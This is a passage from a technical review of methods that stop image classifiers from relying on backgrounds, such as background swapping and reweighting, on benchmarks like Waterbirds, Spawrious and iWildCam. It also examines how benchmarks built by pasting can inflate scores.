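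An attribution map shows which region the network uses, but that region may be the wrong one. On Waterbirds, the network mostly used the bird. On Dominoes, where each image has a handwritten digit above a picture of a car or truck, it mostly used the digit, which matched the label in 90% of the training images. Noohdani and colleagues therefore run the method twice, once with the high-scoring region as the object and once with the rest of the image, and keep the version with the higher worst-group accuracy on validation images. The supplement to *Decompose-and-Compose* gives both results:

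| Dataset | High-scoring region treated as the object | Rest of the image treated as the object |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.4% | 22.6% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs in household scenes) | 79% | 45% |
| Dominoes | 19.6% | 89.2% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 84.6% | 83.9% |

The wrong choice ruins the classifier on three of the four datasets, and making the right choice requires group-labelled validation images that include the minority groups. If the validation images contained no exceptions to the correlation, a classifier that uses the digit and one that uses the vehicle could both score perfectly. The method removes the need for group labels in the training set, but it does not solve the problem of a group with no images.

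With that choice made, worst-group accuracy on the test images was as follows:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | GroupDRO | DFR | Decompose-and-Compose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 91.4% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| MetaShift | 61.3% | 66.0% | 72.8% | 78.3% |
| Dominoes | 72.8% | not reported | 90.0% | 89.2% |
| CelebA | 41.7% | 88.9% | 88.3% | 81.9% |

Recombining images did about as well as DFR on Waterbirds and Dominoes. After the initial training, it took 19 minutes on Waterbirds, compared with 4 for DFR, but DFR needs group labels both to fit its last layer and to choose settings. Recombination's 5.5-point lead on MetaShift may reflect the dataset's design, because the test scenes do not occur in training and recombination shows the classifier more pairings of animal and scene than balancing does.

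On CelebA, recombination scored 6.4 points lower than DFR. The spurious features in these portraits include sex and aspects of the hair other than its colour. According to the dataset's labels, 0.6% of blond people are bald or wear a hat, compared with 8.2% of the others. Moving a hairstyle onto another image transfers its shape as well as its colour. The supplement to *Decompose-and-Compose* also reports that the attribution maps do not seem to capture all of the hair.

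### A detector trained on 287 images

For AutoBackSwap, one person divided each of 287 Waterbirds images into a 16 × 16 grid and marked the squares that contained part of the bird. This took slightly more than four hours, or less than a minute per image. A small network learned from these labels to find the birds in the whole training set.

Roder and Schweighofer take two masks from the detector. A strict mask cuts out the bird with as little background as possible, and a generous mask removes the whole bird from the background. AOT-GAN, an inpainting network, fills the hole. They randomly rotate, resize and shift the bird before pasting it.

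They pick one of the two bird classes at random and take a background from an image of that class, without using background labels. About half of the chosen backgrounds therefore show water, whichever bird goes on top. The original images are not part of the training set, so they cannot bring the correlation back.

### Waterbirds without minority groups

In the central experiment, Roder and Schweighofer trained each method on the standard Waterbirds set and again on the same set without its 240 minority images. They did this with a ResNet-50 and with a vision transformer, a newer network design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the full test set.

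| Method | ResNet-50, with minority groups | ResNet-50, without | Vision transformer, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% | 21.4% |
| Ordinary training with blended images and altered colours | 74.3% | 15.9% | 19.4% |
| GroupDRO | 82.2% | 27.6% | 20.4% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% | 20.9% |
| Chang and colleagues | 85.7% | 79.1% | 45.5% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 92.2% | 89.8% |

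Without the minority groups, AutoBackSwap loses less than a point with the ResNet-50, while DFR loses more than 75. DFR loses so much because an empty group adds nothing to a weighted sum, however large its weight. In the earlier classifier with the score w₁h + w₂b, h stands for the bird and b for the background (+1 for waterbird or water, −1 for landbird or land). In every remaining image h equals b, so the score is (w₁ + w₂)h. The data therefore determine the sum of the two weights, but not how it is divided between bird and background.

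Reweighting can only change the balance between landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, and the background-only rule classifies both groups correctly. GroupDRO minimizes the larger of the two groups' losses, but the same rule can bring both losses close to zero. A waterbird pasted onto land has h = 1 and b = −1, so its score is w₁ − w₂, which is positive only if the bird's weight, w₁, is larger than the background's weight, w₂.

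DFR did even worse than the network it started from. Roder and Schweighofer don't explain why, but the cause may be the penalty on DFR's last layer, which favours using few features. When bird and background predict the label equally well, DFR could keep the background features and drop the bird features as redundant.

The network may still have learned useful features of birds despite the low score. Kirichenko and colleagues found good bird features even in a network trained without minority images, and they argue that such features are good enough if the last layer can be retrained on balanced data. Here, DFR lacked a small set of real minority images for that retraining. Where someone can collect such a set, even if only to retrain the last layer, reweighting may again be enough.

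Chang and colleagues' method also creates images that break the correlation, but its worst-group error was 20.9%, compared with 7.8% for AutoBackSwap, a gap of 13.1 points. Poor masks cannot be the cause, because their method had the dataset's true masks in this experiment. One possible cause is that it keeps the original images, in which the background now predicts the label perfectly, but the experiment does not test this separately. With the vision transformer the gap grew to 44.3 points, but Roder and Schweighofer did not retune the methods for that network.

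More variety alone does not help either. Blending images, pasting patches from one into another and changing colours lowered the ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 33.4% to 15.9%.

When the minority groups are present, the case for swapping is much weaker. AutoBackSwap leads DFR by 2.3 points in this table, but Kirichenko and colleagues reported 92.9% for DFR, practically the same as AutoBackSwap's 93.0%. The table's 82.2% for GroupDRO is also well below the 91.4% in other papers. Roder and Schweighofer used plain validation accuracy to decide when to stop training, to avoid using group information, and Idrissi and colleagues found that choosing settings this way can lower scores by 10 points or more.

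Roder and Schweighofer tuned all methods with the minority groups present and kept those settings when they removed the groups, so the second experiment still used some information about them. All the test images are also composites, which could favour a classifier trained on composites.

### Generated dogs and vehicles

Spawrious avoids pasted test images because a text-to-image model generated each dog together with its surroundings. In its one-to-one versions, each breed has its own background in 90% of the training images and a background common to all breeds in the other 10%. In the many-to-many versions, two breeds share one pair of backgrounds in all training images, and the other two breeds share another pair. The test images use different pairings of breeds and backgrounds.

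| Spawrious version | Ordinary training | GroupDRO | DFR | Chang and colleagues | AutoBackSwap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 89.1% | 91.9% | 89.6% | 93.3% | 88.9% |
| One-to-one, medium | 34.5% | 54.9% | 45.2% | 70.4% | 72.5% |
| One-to-one, hard | 71.7% | 80.1% | 64.5% | 74.9% | 81.4% |
| Many-to-many, easy | 81.1% | 77.6% | 75.8% | 89.5% | 92.6% |
| Many-to-many, medium | 50.7% | 47.3% | 49.8% | 77.8% | 78.0% |
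| Many-to-many, hard | 51.3% | 47.1% | 39.1% | 66.7% | 64.3% |

These worst-group accuracies fit the explanation for Waterbirds. GroupDRO beats ordinary training in all three one-to-one versions, where the shared background gives it some exceptions to learn from. In the many-to-many versions, GroupDRO and DFR do worse than ordinary training.

AutoBackSwap has the highest worst-group accuracy in four of the six versions. In the easiest version it scores slightly below ordinary training, even though Roder and Schweighofer tuned all the methods on that version. In the hardest many-to-many version it scores 2.4 points below Chang and colleagues' method, but its results there varied by 6.6 points between runs. Averaged over all six versions, AutoBackSwap reaches 79.6% and Chang and colleagues' method 78.8%. The large lead on Waterbirds without minority groups therefore does not carry over to these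 images.

Roder and Schweighofer created Spurious Vehicles with another text-to-image model. It follows the many-to-many design, with four types of vehicle in four settings. Worst-group accuracy was 9.5% with ordinary training, 9.2% with DFR and 4.8% with GroupDRO. AutoBackSwap reached 87.2% and Chang and colleagues' method 87.5%, a difference of less than one image in a group of 256. AutoBackSwap reached 90.1% when it used full pixel-level masks instead of its own detector.

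For both generated datasets, Roder and Schweighofer labelled the detector's training images without any hand labelling, by taking outlines from SAM 3 for 400 images and reducing them to the same coarse grid. They acknowledge that anyone who already has outlines for the whole training set should use those instead of the detector.

### Which steps matter

Masks that cut into the bird reduce accuracy much more than masks that include some background. Roder and Schweighofer relabelled the 287 images using Waterbirds' true outlines. When they marked every grid square that contained even one pixel of the bird, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly. It fell sharply, and average accuracy fell too, when they marked only squares that the bird filled completely. Masks made this way cut off thin parts, such as legs and beaks, and can leave pieces of the bird in the background.

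In *ForAug*, Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025) found the same asymmetry on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. Enlarging the masks hardly affected accuracy, while shrinking them quickly lowered it.

An oversized mask leaves a strip of scenery around the bird, which a model could in theory learn to use as a shortcut. In the Waterbirds experiment, the strip was at most one grid square wide, which may be too narrow for that. Coarser grids of 8 × 8 or 4 × 4 squares did cause large losses, but they both include more scenery and lose more of the bird's shape, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two caused the losses.

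Knowing whether each background is land or water makes little difference to worst-group accuracy. With the minority groups present, accuracy was 93.8% when land or water was chosen with equal probability, 93.0% when the choice was made by bird class, and 93.1% when backgrounds were chosen regardless of type. Without the minority groups, the figures were 92.2%, 92.2% and 91.7%. All three methods make the background independent of the bird and differ only in the share of water backgrounds, which is about 50%, 50% and 26% respectively.

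Infill quality also has a small effect. Worst-group accuracy with AOT-GAN was only about 2 points higher than with simple fills, such as the average colour of the remaining background or its pixels in random order. Plain grey and noise did somewhat worse.

Nauen and colleagues report a gain of 25.7 points from infilled backgrounds, which seems to contradict this. They trained a vision transformer on ImageNet and added one component at a time:

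| Training images | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Objects pasted onto complete photographs, in varying sizes | 43.0% |
| Objects pasted onto backgrounds with their own object removed and the hole filled | 68.7% |
| The same, mixed with original photographs | 81.2% |
| The same, with softened edges around the pasted object | 81.3% |

In the first row, the background still shows its original object, so an image labelled "dog" may also contain a car. The 25.7 points measure the benefit of removing that object. Roder and Schweighofer removed it in every variant and compared only what they put in its place.

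The large gain from adding original photographs suggests that training on composites alone can reduce accuracy. Without the originals, the network's accuracy was 10.4 points lower than the 79.1% it reached when trained without composites. AutoBackSwap's training set also contains no originals, but its Waterbirds test images are composites, so testing on them would not reveal such a loss.

### What is left for a generative model

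On Waterbirds, a generative model contributes little to background swapping. The detector finds the bird, the dataset supplies the land and water backgrounds, and random pairing breaks the correlation between bird and background. Even poor infill does limited harm, because filled patches appear behind both kinds of bird and don't indicate the label. Decompose-and-Compose covers leftover objects with a plain colour and still reaches 92.3%.

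The infill matters more in Chang and colleagues' emptied images, because every visible patch is paired with the instruction to avoid the old label. The counterfactual therefore depends partly on a convincing infill.

A generator could also supply backgrounds that a dataset lacks. If all the training photographs of both kinds of bird showed land, swapping could never put a bird on water, but a diffusion model could paint a lake. Roder and Schweighofer's composites can place an object where it could not stand or at the wrong size for the scene, and they suggest using a generative model to blend object and background into a consistent picture. Cutting and pasting also can't separate cues within the object itself, such as the colour and shape of hair in CelebA. Changing one while keeping the other requires editing the object's own pixels.

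## What benchmarks made by pasting can and cannot show

AutoBackSwap reached 92.2% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without minority groups, but the classifier was both trained and tested on composite images. Both sets combine the same kinds of birds and scenery in much the same way, so the score may overstate how well the classifier would do on photographs.

### How Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds

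The birds come from CUB (short for Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), a collection of photographs with species names and pixel-level masks. The scenery comes from Places, a collection of photographs sorted by type of scene. Sagawa and colleagues combined them in four steps:

1. They labelled seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) "waterbird", and every other species "landbird".
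2. They cut each bird out along its mask.
3. They pasted it onto an ocean or natural lake, or onto a bamboo or broadleaf forest.
4. They gave 95% of the training birds the matching type of background, but split each kind evenly between land and water in the validation and test sets.

The benchmark uses CUB's official split into training and test photographs, with a fifth of the training photographs reserved for validation. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) reports 4,795 training, 1,200 validation and 5,794 test images for a copy made by the same procedure. Copies can differ slightly because the procedure involves random choices.

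Some of the Places scenes already contain birds. A landbird pasted onto a lake with ducks is still labeled "landbird", although the picture shows both kinds. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) treats such cases as label noise and uses a version of Waterbirds regenerated without them.

The edges of the cut-outs are a subtler problem. Every bird has one, so it doesn't reveal the label, but it can reveal which pixels belong to the bird. A network trained on composites could learn to detect the outline of a pasted object, which would help it on other composites but not on photographs. Conversely, networks trained on photographs can do worse on composites. One lost 14 points on ImageNet-9 when Xiao and colleagues pasted the objects onto backgrounds from the same class.

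### Why swapped backgrounds can match the test images

The recipe for AutoBackSwap's training images is close to the recipe for the test images:

| | Waterbirds test images | AutoBackSwap training images |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | CUB | CUB, by way of the Waterbirds training set |
| Masks | Supplied with CUB | Predicted by a detector |
| Scenery | Four types of scene from Places | The same four types, with the original bird's place filled in |
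| Share of water backgrounds | 50% for each kind of bird | About 50% for each kind of bird |
| Joining | Pasting | Pasting, after random rotation, resizing and shifting |

Write y for the kind of bird, o for the cut-out, t for the type of background (land or water) and s for the particular scene. The probability of any combination in Waterbirds is

p(y) · p(o | y) · p(t | y) · p(s | t).

The training and test sets have almost the same p(y). They also draw their cut-outs and scenes from the same collections, so p(o | y) and p(s | t) are the same too. Only p(t | y) differs much, at 95% or 5% in training and 50% in the test. Swapping backgrounds at random replaces exactly this factor. With perfect masks and infill, the swapped images would follow almost the same distribution as the test images, so the test would only measure how well the network handles new samples from its training distribution.

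Ilse and colleagues' condition for a valid edit leads to the same conclusion. They require the result to match what a real change of scene would have produced. In a photograph, that involves light, reflections, the bird's behaviour and water that hides its legs. Waterbirds images are made by pasting, so a method that pastes satisfies the condition almost automatically. A high score shows that the method found the birds and that random pairing broke the correlation. It doesn't show whether a pasted bird is a good substitute for a photographed one, as real applications assume.

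Pasting also affects comparisons with reweighting. With real photographs, reweighting would have the advantage of using genuine rare images, while swapped images are imitations. On Waterbirds, it loses that advantage because the rare images are also pasted.

### A method that repeats the recipe

The clearest example is *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, in which Youssef Zaazou and Mark Thomas paste CUB birds onto Places scenes for training and then test on Waterbirds. Their method, background-invariant anchor pre-training, changes the vision encoder of CLIP or of SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same type. It pastes a bird onto K = 10 random scenes, runs the composites through a frozen copy f* of the encoder and averages the features:

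z̄ = (1/K) Σₖ f*(paste(o, sₖ)).

This average, scaled to length 1, is the bird's *anchor*. The method assumes that an image's features are roughly the sum of an object part and a background part, so averaging keeps the object part and leaves a mean background that is nearly the same for every bird. The method then pastes each bird onto five random scenes and trains the encoder to give all five images features that point in the same direction as the anchor. Finally, it freezes the encoder and trains a linear classifier on the encoder's features for the Waterbirds training set.

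Zaazou and Thomas also trained a control on the same kind of composites with an ordinary classification loss, followed by the same linear classifier. These are the worst-group accuracies with CLIP:

| Method | 95% correlation in training | 100% correlation (no minority groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified encoder | 61.6% | 24.5% |
| Control with the same composites | 82.7% | 71.4% |
| DFR | 91.3% | not reported |
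| Anchor pre-training | 92.1% | 91.8% |

The control shows that training on composites does not guarantee a top score. Without minority groups, anchor pre-training scores 20 points higher than the control. But that margin depends on the starting model. With OpenAI's version of CLIP, it was only 3.7 points (91.1% against 87.4%).

Zaazou and Thomas kept test images out of training by removing every CUB photograph that appears in the Waterbirds validation or test set. Sagawa and colleagues had divided CUB among the three Waterbirds sets, so this should leave only the birds in the training set. The procedure therefore amounts to swapping backgrounds in the Waterbirds training set, with CUB's own masks and many more types of scenery.

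Zaazou and Thomas describe no similar filter for the backgrounds in this experiment. Their 50 types of scene include "ocean", which is also one of the four types in Waterbirds, so the same photograph of the sea could appear in both training and testing. They did keep training and test backgrounds separate in another experiment, which pasted men and women into kitchens and building sites. An overlap would not reveal any labels, because the training procedure pairs birds and scenes at random. But it could train the encoder to ignore the same scenes that appear in the test.

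Even with perfect filters, the species, the source of the masks and the pasting would stay the same. Zaazou and Thomas describe Waterbirds as an in-distribution task for their method, and one of their experiments shows how much this matters. They replaced the individual anchors with two random vectors at right angles, one as the target for all waterbirds and the other for all landbirds. They tested the result on Waterbirds and on photographs of two of their CounterAnimal pairs, in which the backgrounds are mostly swapped between training and test.

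| Test, with random targets | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 93.5% | 90.2% |
| Bulbul or brambling (photographs) | 23.1% | 11.7% |
| Ptarmigan or prairie chicken (photographs) | 14.7% | 7.1% |

Zaazou and Thomas suggest that the encoder may have forgotten how to recognize birds outside its training images. Forgetting alone would give about 50% accuracy in a choice between two species. Accuracy averaged 15% to 23%, which suggests that the classifier was following the backgrounds and that the encoder's insensitivity to them had not transferred to photographs.

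With the proper anchors, worst-group accuracy on the photographs was more than 10 points higher than with the unmodified encoder, so the full method carries over to some extent. But on Waterbirds, the full method and the version with random targets differ by less than 2 points, so someone who looked only at that benchmark could easily have chosen the wrong one.

Waterbirds also doesn't measure what a model loses in training. After anchor pre-training, CLIP's zero-shot accuracy fell from 81% to 1% on ocean scenes and from 93% to 0% on classrooms. Zaazou and Thomas accept this loss as a consequence of ignoring backgrounds, but it would matter to anyone who wanted to use the encoder for other tasks.

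### Spawrious and generated training images

Spawrious, which Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues published in 2023, contains images of bulldogs, corgis, dachshunds and labradors that come from a text-to-image model and have no cut edges. A method that pastes dogs onto backgrounds cannot reproduce these images exactly, so Spawrious is a more independent test of pasting than Waterbirds is. It is only partly independent, because Roder and Schweighofer take both the dogs and the backgrounds for their composites from Spawrious's training images.

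As a test of methods that generate whole training images, Spawrious has the same weakness that Waterbirds has as a test of pasting methods. Suppose a researcher adds a text-to-image model's pictures of corgis on beaches to the training set. If the test images come from the same model or a similar one, both sets will share quirks such as a common pose or exaggerated ears. A classifier can then score well by learning how corgis look in the model's images. Any error in how the model depicts the breed would also appear in both sets under the same label, so the test could not reveal it.

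AutoBackSwap far outperformed Chang and colleagues' method on Waterbirds without minority groups, but its lead nearly disappeared on Spawrious. This is consistent with Waterbirds favouring methods that closely imitate its construction. However, the two datasets also differ in their classes, backgrounds and correlation strengths, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of pasting.

### Three tests of a benchmark

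Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, examined whether the same remedies work across popular benchmarks. They started from the published results of SubpopBench, a software library that Yang, Zhang and colleagues used to compare 22 methods in 2023. DFR had the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but the second-lowest on NICO++, the collection of photographs grouped by setting. Across all the methods, scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated.

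Bell and colleagues then proposed three requirements for a benchmark and ran the methods themselves:

- *ERM failure*: an ordinarily trained network must do much worse on some groups than on others. They measured this by the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
- *Discriminative power*: different methods must get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
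- *Convergent validity*: the benchmark must agree more closely with benchmarks that pose a similar problem than with those that don't.

The third requirement needs a measure of how similar two problems are. Bell and colleagues use a statistic K, which compares an ordinary network with one trained by reweighting:

K = log [ P(correct labels in the worst group | reweighted network) / P(correct labels in the worst group | ordinary network) ].

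A high K means the spurious correlation causes much of the difficulty. At K = 0, reweighting makes no difference to the worst group. Waterbirds has a K of 1.32. If this is a per-image average using natural logarithms, as its size suggests, the reweighted network typically assigns the correct answer about 3.7 times as much probability as the ordinary network does.

Bell and colleagues tested K on altered versions of Waterbirds. K rose when they strengthened the correlation between background and label or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds or replaced them with grey. Mutual information between background and label, a common alternative, doesn't change when noise is added to the images, because it depends only on how often each background occurs with each label.

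For each benchmark, they plotted its agreement with every other benchmark against the difference in K between the two. Agreement should fall as the difference grows, and they measured convergent validity by how steeply it falls.

| Benchmark | Images | K | Spread across groups (points) | Spread across methods (points) | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Pasted | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
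| Citybirds | Pasted | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | Portraits | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| MetaShift | Photographs | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNet-9 | Photographs | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |

Waterbirds passes all three tests and ties for the highest convergent validity. Its disagreement with NICO++ does not count against it, because NICO++'s K of −0.47 indicates that the spurious correlation is not the main difficulty in that benchmark.

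The result is less independent than it looks, because Citybirds, which shares first place, is a clone of Waterbirds. Bell and colleagues made it with Sagawa and colleagues' script, replacing the forests and water with streets and farmland. The two datasets have the same K and the same construction, so their agreement helps both on the third test. CheXpert, which consists of real X-rays, also has nearly the same K, but the published figure for convergent validity doesn't separate its contribution from that of Citybirds.

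ImageNet-9 fails all three tests. SubpopBench uses the original ImageNet-9 photographs without any information about their backgrounds, so the remedies can balance only the nine classes, and no group consists of objects on unusual backgrounds. Bell and colleagues' verdict therefore applies to ImageNet-9 as a way of ranking remedies, but not to Xiao and colleagues' altered test images, which revealed large background gaps.

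The methods that Bell and colleagues name include GroupDRO, DFR, several forms of reweighting and resampling, and LISA, which blends pairs of existing examples and had the highest Waterbirds score in their own runs (87.0%). None of these methods generates images or swaps backgrounds, so Waterbirds may rank them sensibly and still overrate a method that can imitate its test images. Testing this would require repeating the analysis with background-swapping methods included.

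Bell and colleagues recommend choosing a remedy by calculating K for one's own dataset and using the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the closest K. In five of eight trials, this did at least as well as choosing the method with the best average score across all benchmarks, although most of the differences were small. On Waterbirds, matching by K led to plain reweighting, which scored 86.7%, while choosing by average score led to GroupDRO, which scored 84.8%.

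### Why composites are still useful

Pasting lets researchers make as many examples of a rare group as they need. If Sagawa and colleagues had kept the 95% correlation in the test set, it would contain only about 64 waterbirds on land. They instead put half of each type of bird on each background, which gave them about 640. At 90% accuracy, the larger sample reduces the standard error from 3.8 percentage points to 1.2. They point out that they could do this only because they controlled how the images were made; in CelebA, they could not produce more blond men.

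The same control lets researchers remove a group from the training data and still test on it. Without this, nobody could have measured how badly DFR fails when the minority groups are missing. With photographs, a group too rare to appear in training is usually hard to find for testing too.

Composites also come with known masks, so researchers can damage the masks on purpose. Zaazou and Thomas enlarged theirs by 15 pixels, shrank them by 21 pixels or replaced them with rectangles around the birds. Worst-group accuracy without minority groups fell from 91.6% to 89.9% with enlarged masks, 90.5% with shrunken masks and 82.5% with rectangles. The rectangles did the most harm, presumably because they include a large piece of the original background along with the bird. Shrinking the masks did no more damage than enlarging them, unlike in Roder and Schweighofer's experiments, perhaps because the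 anchors come from an encoder that already recognized many birds.

A benchmark made by pasting can also rule out methods. Background swaps are about as accurate as they can be on pasted images, so a background-swapping method that fails on Waterbirds is unlikely to succeed on photographs, where its edits fit less well.

### Checks that would break the circle

One check is to test on images that join object and background differently from the training images, using other masks and another treatment of the edges, or a generative model that adjusts the light on the object. Zaazou and Thomas blur the edges of their cut-outs slightly to stop the network from using them as a shortcut, but they do so in the same way for every training image, so the network could still learn to rely on the blur. Changing only the backgrounds is a weaker check. Citybirds would show whether a classifier trained on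 forests and lakes can cope with streets, but its birds are still pasted.

Another check is to train a control network on objects pasted back onto their own backgrounds or onto others of the same type. These images have the same kinds of cut edges as images with swapped backgrounds, but they keep the original correlation between object and background. If the control network and a network trained on swapped backgrounds improve equally on a pasted test set, the improvement comes from exposure to pasted images. Any further improvement from swapping comes from breaking the correlation.

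The original Waterbirds training set is already such a control, since it consists of pasted birds with the correlation left in. An ordinary network trained on it still does badly on the minority groups, so familiarity with pasting can't explain AutoBackSwap's gain there. The control matters more when the original training images are photographs and the test images are composites, as on ImageNet-9.

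The most direct check is to test on unedited photographs. This brings back the problem that animals in unusual places may also have unusual poses, and there may be too few photographs of rare combinations for precise estimates. Even so, photographs of two pairs of bird species were enough to expose the failure of Zaazou and Thomas's random targets, which had scored 90.2% on Waterbirds.

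## Background swapping tested on unedited photographs

A classifier tested on unedited photographs can't score higher because it is familiar with the edges left by cutting and pasting. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) ran such a test in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, using photographs from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. They trained on images of animals pasted onto new backgrounds and tested on unedited photographs from cameras not used in training.

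The photographs come from the version of iWildCam in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks. *WILDS* notes that ecologists typically train a classifier on photographs from existing cameras and then use it at new ones. The training set has 129,809 photographs from 243 cameras, sorted into 182 classes. Each camera stays in one place, so its photographs have nearly identical backgrounds. A classifier can learn to recognize the camera and guess the animal that most often walks past it, but this doesn't help at a new location.

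### Pasting animals onto empty frames

Gao and colleagues cut each animal out with a predicted mask and pasted it onto a random frame without an animal. They didn't need inpainting because the training set contains 48,021 such frames. Each photograph had a fixed chance of being edited, between 50% and 90%, so some originals always remained.

They compared two rules for choosing the frame. The first allows an empty frame from any training camera. The second allows only cameras that also photographed the same species. Suppose three cameras have equally many empty frames:

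| Background | Original photographs | Pasted where the species occurs | Pasted anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savanna, camera 1 | 90 zebras, 10 impalas | 50 zebras, 50 impalas | 33 of each species |
| Savanna, camera 2 | 10 zebras, 90 impalas | 50 zebras, 50 impalas | 33 of each species |
| Rainforest, camera 3 | 100 tapirs | 100 tapirs | 33 of each species |

Both rules remove the accident that zebras prefer camera 1. Only the second keeps the fact that tapirs don't live on the savanna.

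In terms of Bayes' rule, split the background b into the habitat h and incidental details s, such as the position of a tree. For a species y,

p(b | y) = p(h | y) · p(s | h, y).

Across all possible cameras, the details give no further information about the species once the habitat is known, so the second factor drops out. In a sample of 243 cameras, the second factor remains, because one particular tree may stand where impalas happen to pass. The first factor is useful everywhere, since wild elephants don't live in Guatemala. Habitat is a spurious feature in the sense used so far, because it doesn't determine the species, but it helps to identify the many animals that are blurred, dark or half hidden.

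Under the second rule, if only one training camera photographed a species, all the new backgrounds for that species come from the same camera, so the species and the camera remain linked.

### Scores at new cameras

Gao and colleagues measured *macro F1*. The F1 score for a class is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision (the share of images the classifier assigns to that class that belong there) and R is recall (the share of that class's images that it finds). Macro F1 is the average of these scores over all classes, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

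| Training method | Known cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46.5% | 30.2% |
| RandAugment (random standard transformations) | 48.9% | 33.3% |
| Cutout (blanks out a patch) | 47.9% | 32.6% |
| MixUp (blends two images) | 45.5% | 28.9% |
| CutMix (pastes in a rectangle from another image) | 45.2% | 28.4% |
| LISA | 45.4% | 29.6% |
| DeepCORAL (makes features similar across cameras) | 42.4% | 30.3% |
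| CDAN (the same aim, with an opposing network) | 41.2% | 28.6% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 39.4% | 27.8% |
| Animals pasted anywhere | 47.1% | 34.7% |
| Animals pasted where the species occurs | 50.2% | 36.5% |

Pasting animals onto any background gained 4.5 points at new cameras, and restricting the choice of backgrounds gained another 1.8. Both versions produce the same kind of cut edges, so the extra 1.8 points come from the choice of background. The 4.5 points are harder to attribute, because there was no control with animals pasted back onto frames from their own camera. RandAugment gained 3.1 points without replacing any backgrounds.

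Another check supports the habitat explanation. Gao and colleagues used approximate coordinates to work out which country many of the cameras were in, then pasted animals only onto backgrounds from the same country. The score was 36.7%, practically the same as with the species rule.

Full background invariance was therefore less accurate than a more selective edit, but it still beat ordinary training. The methods that push features to be the same at every camera did worse, gaining at most 0.1 points. Invariant risk minimization had the smallest drop between known and new cameras, 11.6 points, but also the lowest score at new cameras. A small drop, like a small background gap, can hide poor performance in both of the conditions being compared.

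Selective pasting had a larger advantage for sound. Gao and colleagues pasted bird calls onto recordings from other microphones, where the sounds of insects and rain indicate the habitat. Macro F1 at new microphones was 27.8% with ordinary training, 33.7% when calls were pasted onto recordings from any region, and 37.8% when they were pasted onto recordings from the same region. The three regions share almost no bird species, so the habitat is especially informative about which species is calling.

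Starting from a better network helped more than either kind of pasting. A large CLIP model fine-tuned on the unedited iWildCam photographs reached a macro F1 of 43.5% at new cameras, and selective pasting raised this to 45.5%. Gao and colleagues did not compare pasting with GroupDRO or reweighting, and macro F1 does not measure worst-group accuracy, so it is unclear whether reweighting would have done as well.

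### Why selective edits can win, in a linear model

Gao and colleagues analysed a simplified version of the problem. Each camera has p background features, of which pₕ describe the habitat and the rest are incidental. Each photograph shows these features with noise, and γ² is the variance between cameras divided by the variance of that noise. The model trains on unlimited photographs from each of D cameras to predict a quantity that depends on the animal and the habitat.

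C is the reduction in squared error that the best predictor gets from the habitat features. The theorems bound the excess error at new cameras, which is the error beyond the best predictor's. The last column gives these bounds for 250 cameras, with the other values taken from Gao and colleagues' simulations (5 habitat features, 500 incidental features and γ² = 10).

| Training | Excess error | Example |
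|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, or with transformations that leave the background alone | At least C(1 − D/p), if D < p | At least 50% of C |
| All background features randomized | Exactly C | 100% of C |
| Only incidental features randomized | At most C[1/D + 2(pₕ + 2) log(4Dpₕ) / (D(1 + γ²r)²)] | At most 3.4% of C |

(Here r is a number between 0 and 1 for which D > 2(pₕ + 2) log(4Dpₕ)/(1 − r)². The example uses r = 0.3.)

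Ordinary training fails because there are fewer cameras than background features, so the model can recognize each camera by its incidental details and memorize the habitat that goes with them. Training improves with more cameras but not with more photographs from the same ones. Randomizing only the incidental details leaves five background features to learn, and 250 cameras are plenty for that. Randomizing the whole background discards useful information about the habitat, however many cameras there are.

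The first row is only a lower bound, so the theorems don't prove that full randomization is worse than ordinary training. In simulations with only 5,000 examples, full randomization did better than ordinary training when there were few cameras and worse when there were many. The iWildCam result resembles the case with few cameras. Pasting anywhere also left some real photographs unedited, so it didn't completely remove the habitat cue.

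The case for keeping the habitat also depends on where people use the classifier. Gao and colleagues aim for good average performance at new cameras drawn from the same population as the training cameras. In a zoo, the same habitat cue would mislead the classifier. Veitch and colleagues' theorems concern the worst case over a range of environments, and under their conditions they favour invariance because a cue that helps in one environment can mislead in another.

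### Large gains on composites, small gains on photographs

*Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (Ryali, Schwab and Morcos, 2021) tested the same classifiers on composites and on unedited photographs, so its results show how much the choice of test matters. In *self-supervised learning*, a network first learns features from images without labels. The three methods used in the paper, MoCo-v2, BYOL and SwAV, train the network to match two altered views of each image, much like the encoder that von Kügelgen and colleagues analysed. If both views show the same lake, the network can use the lake to match them.

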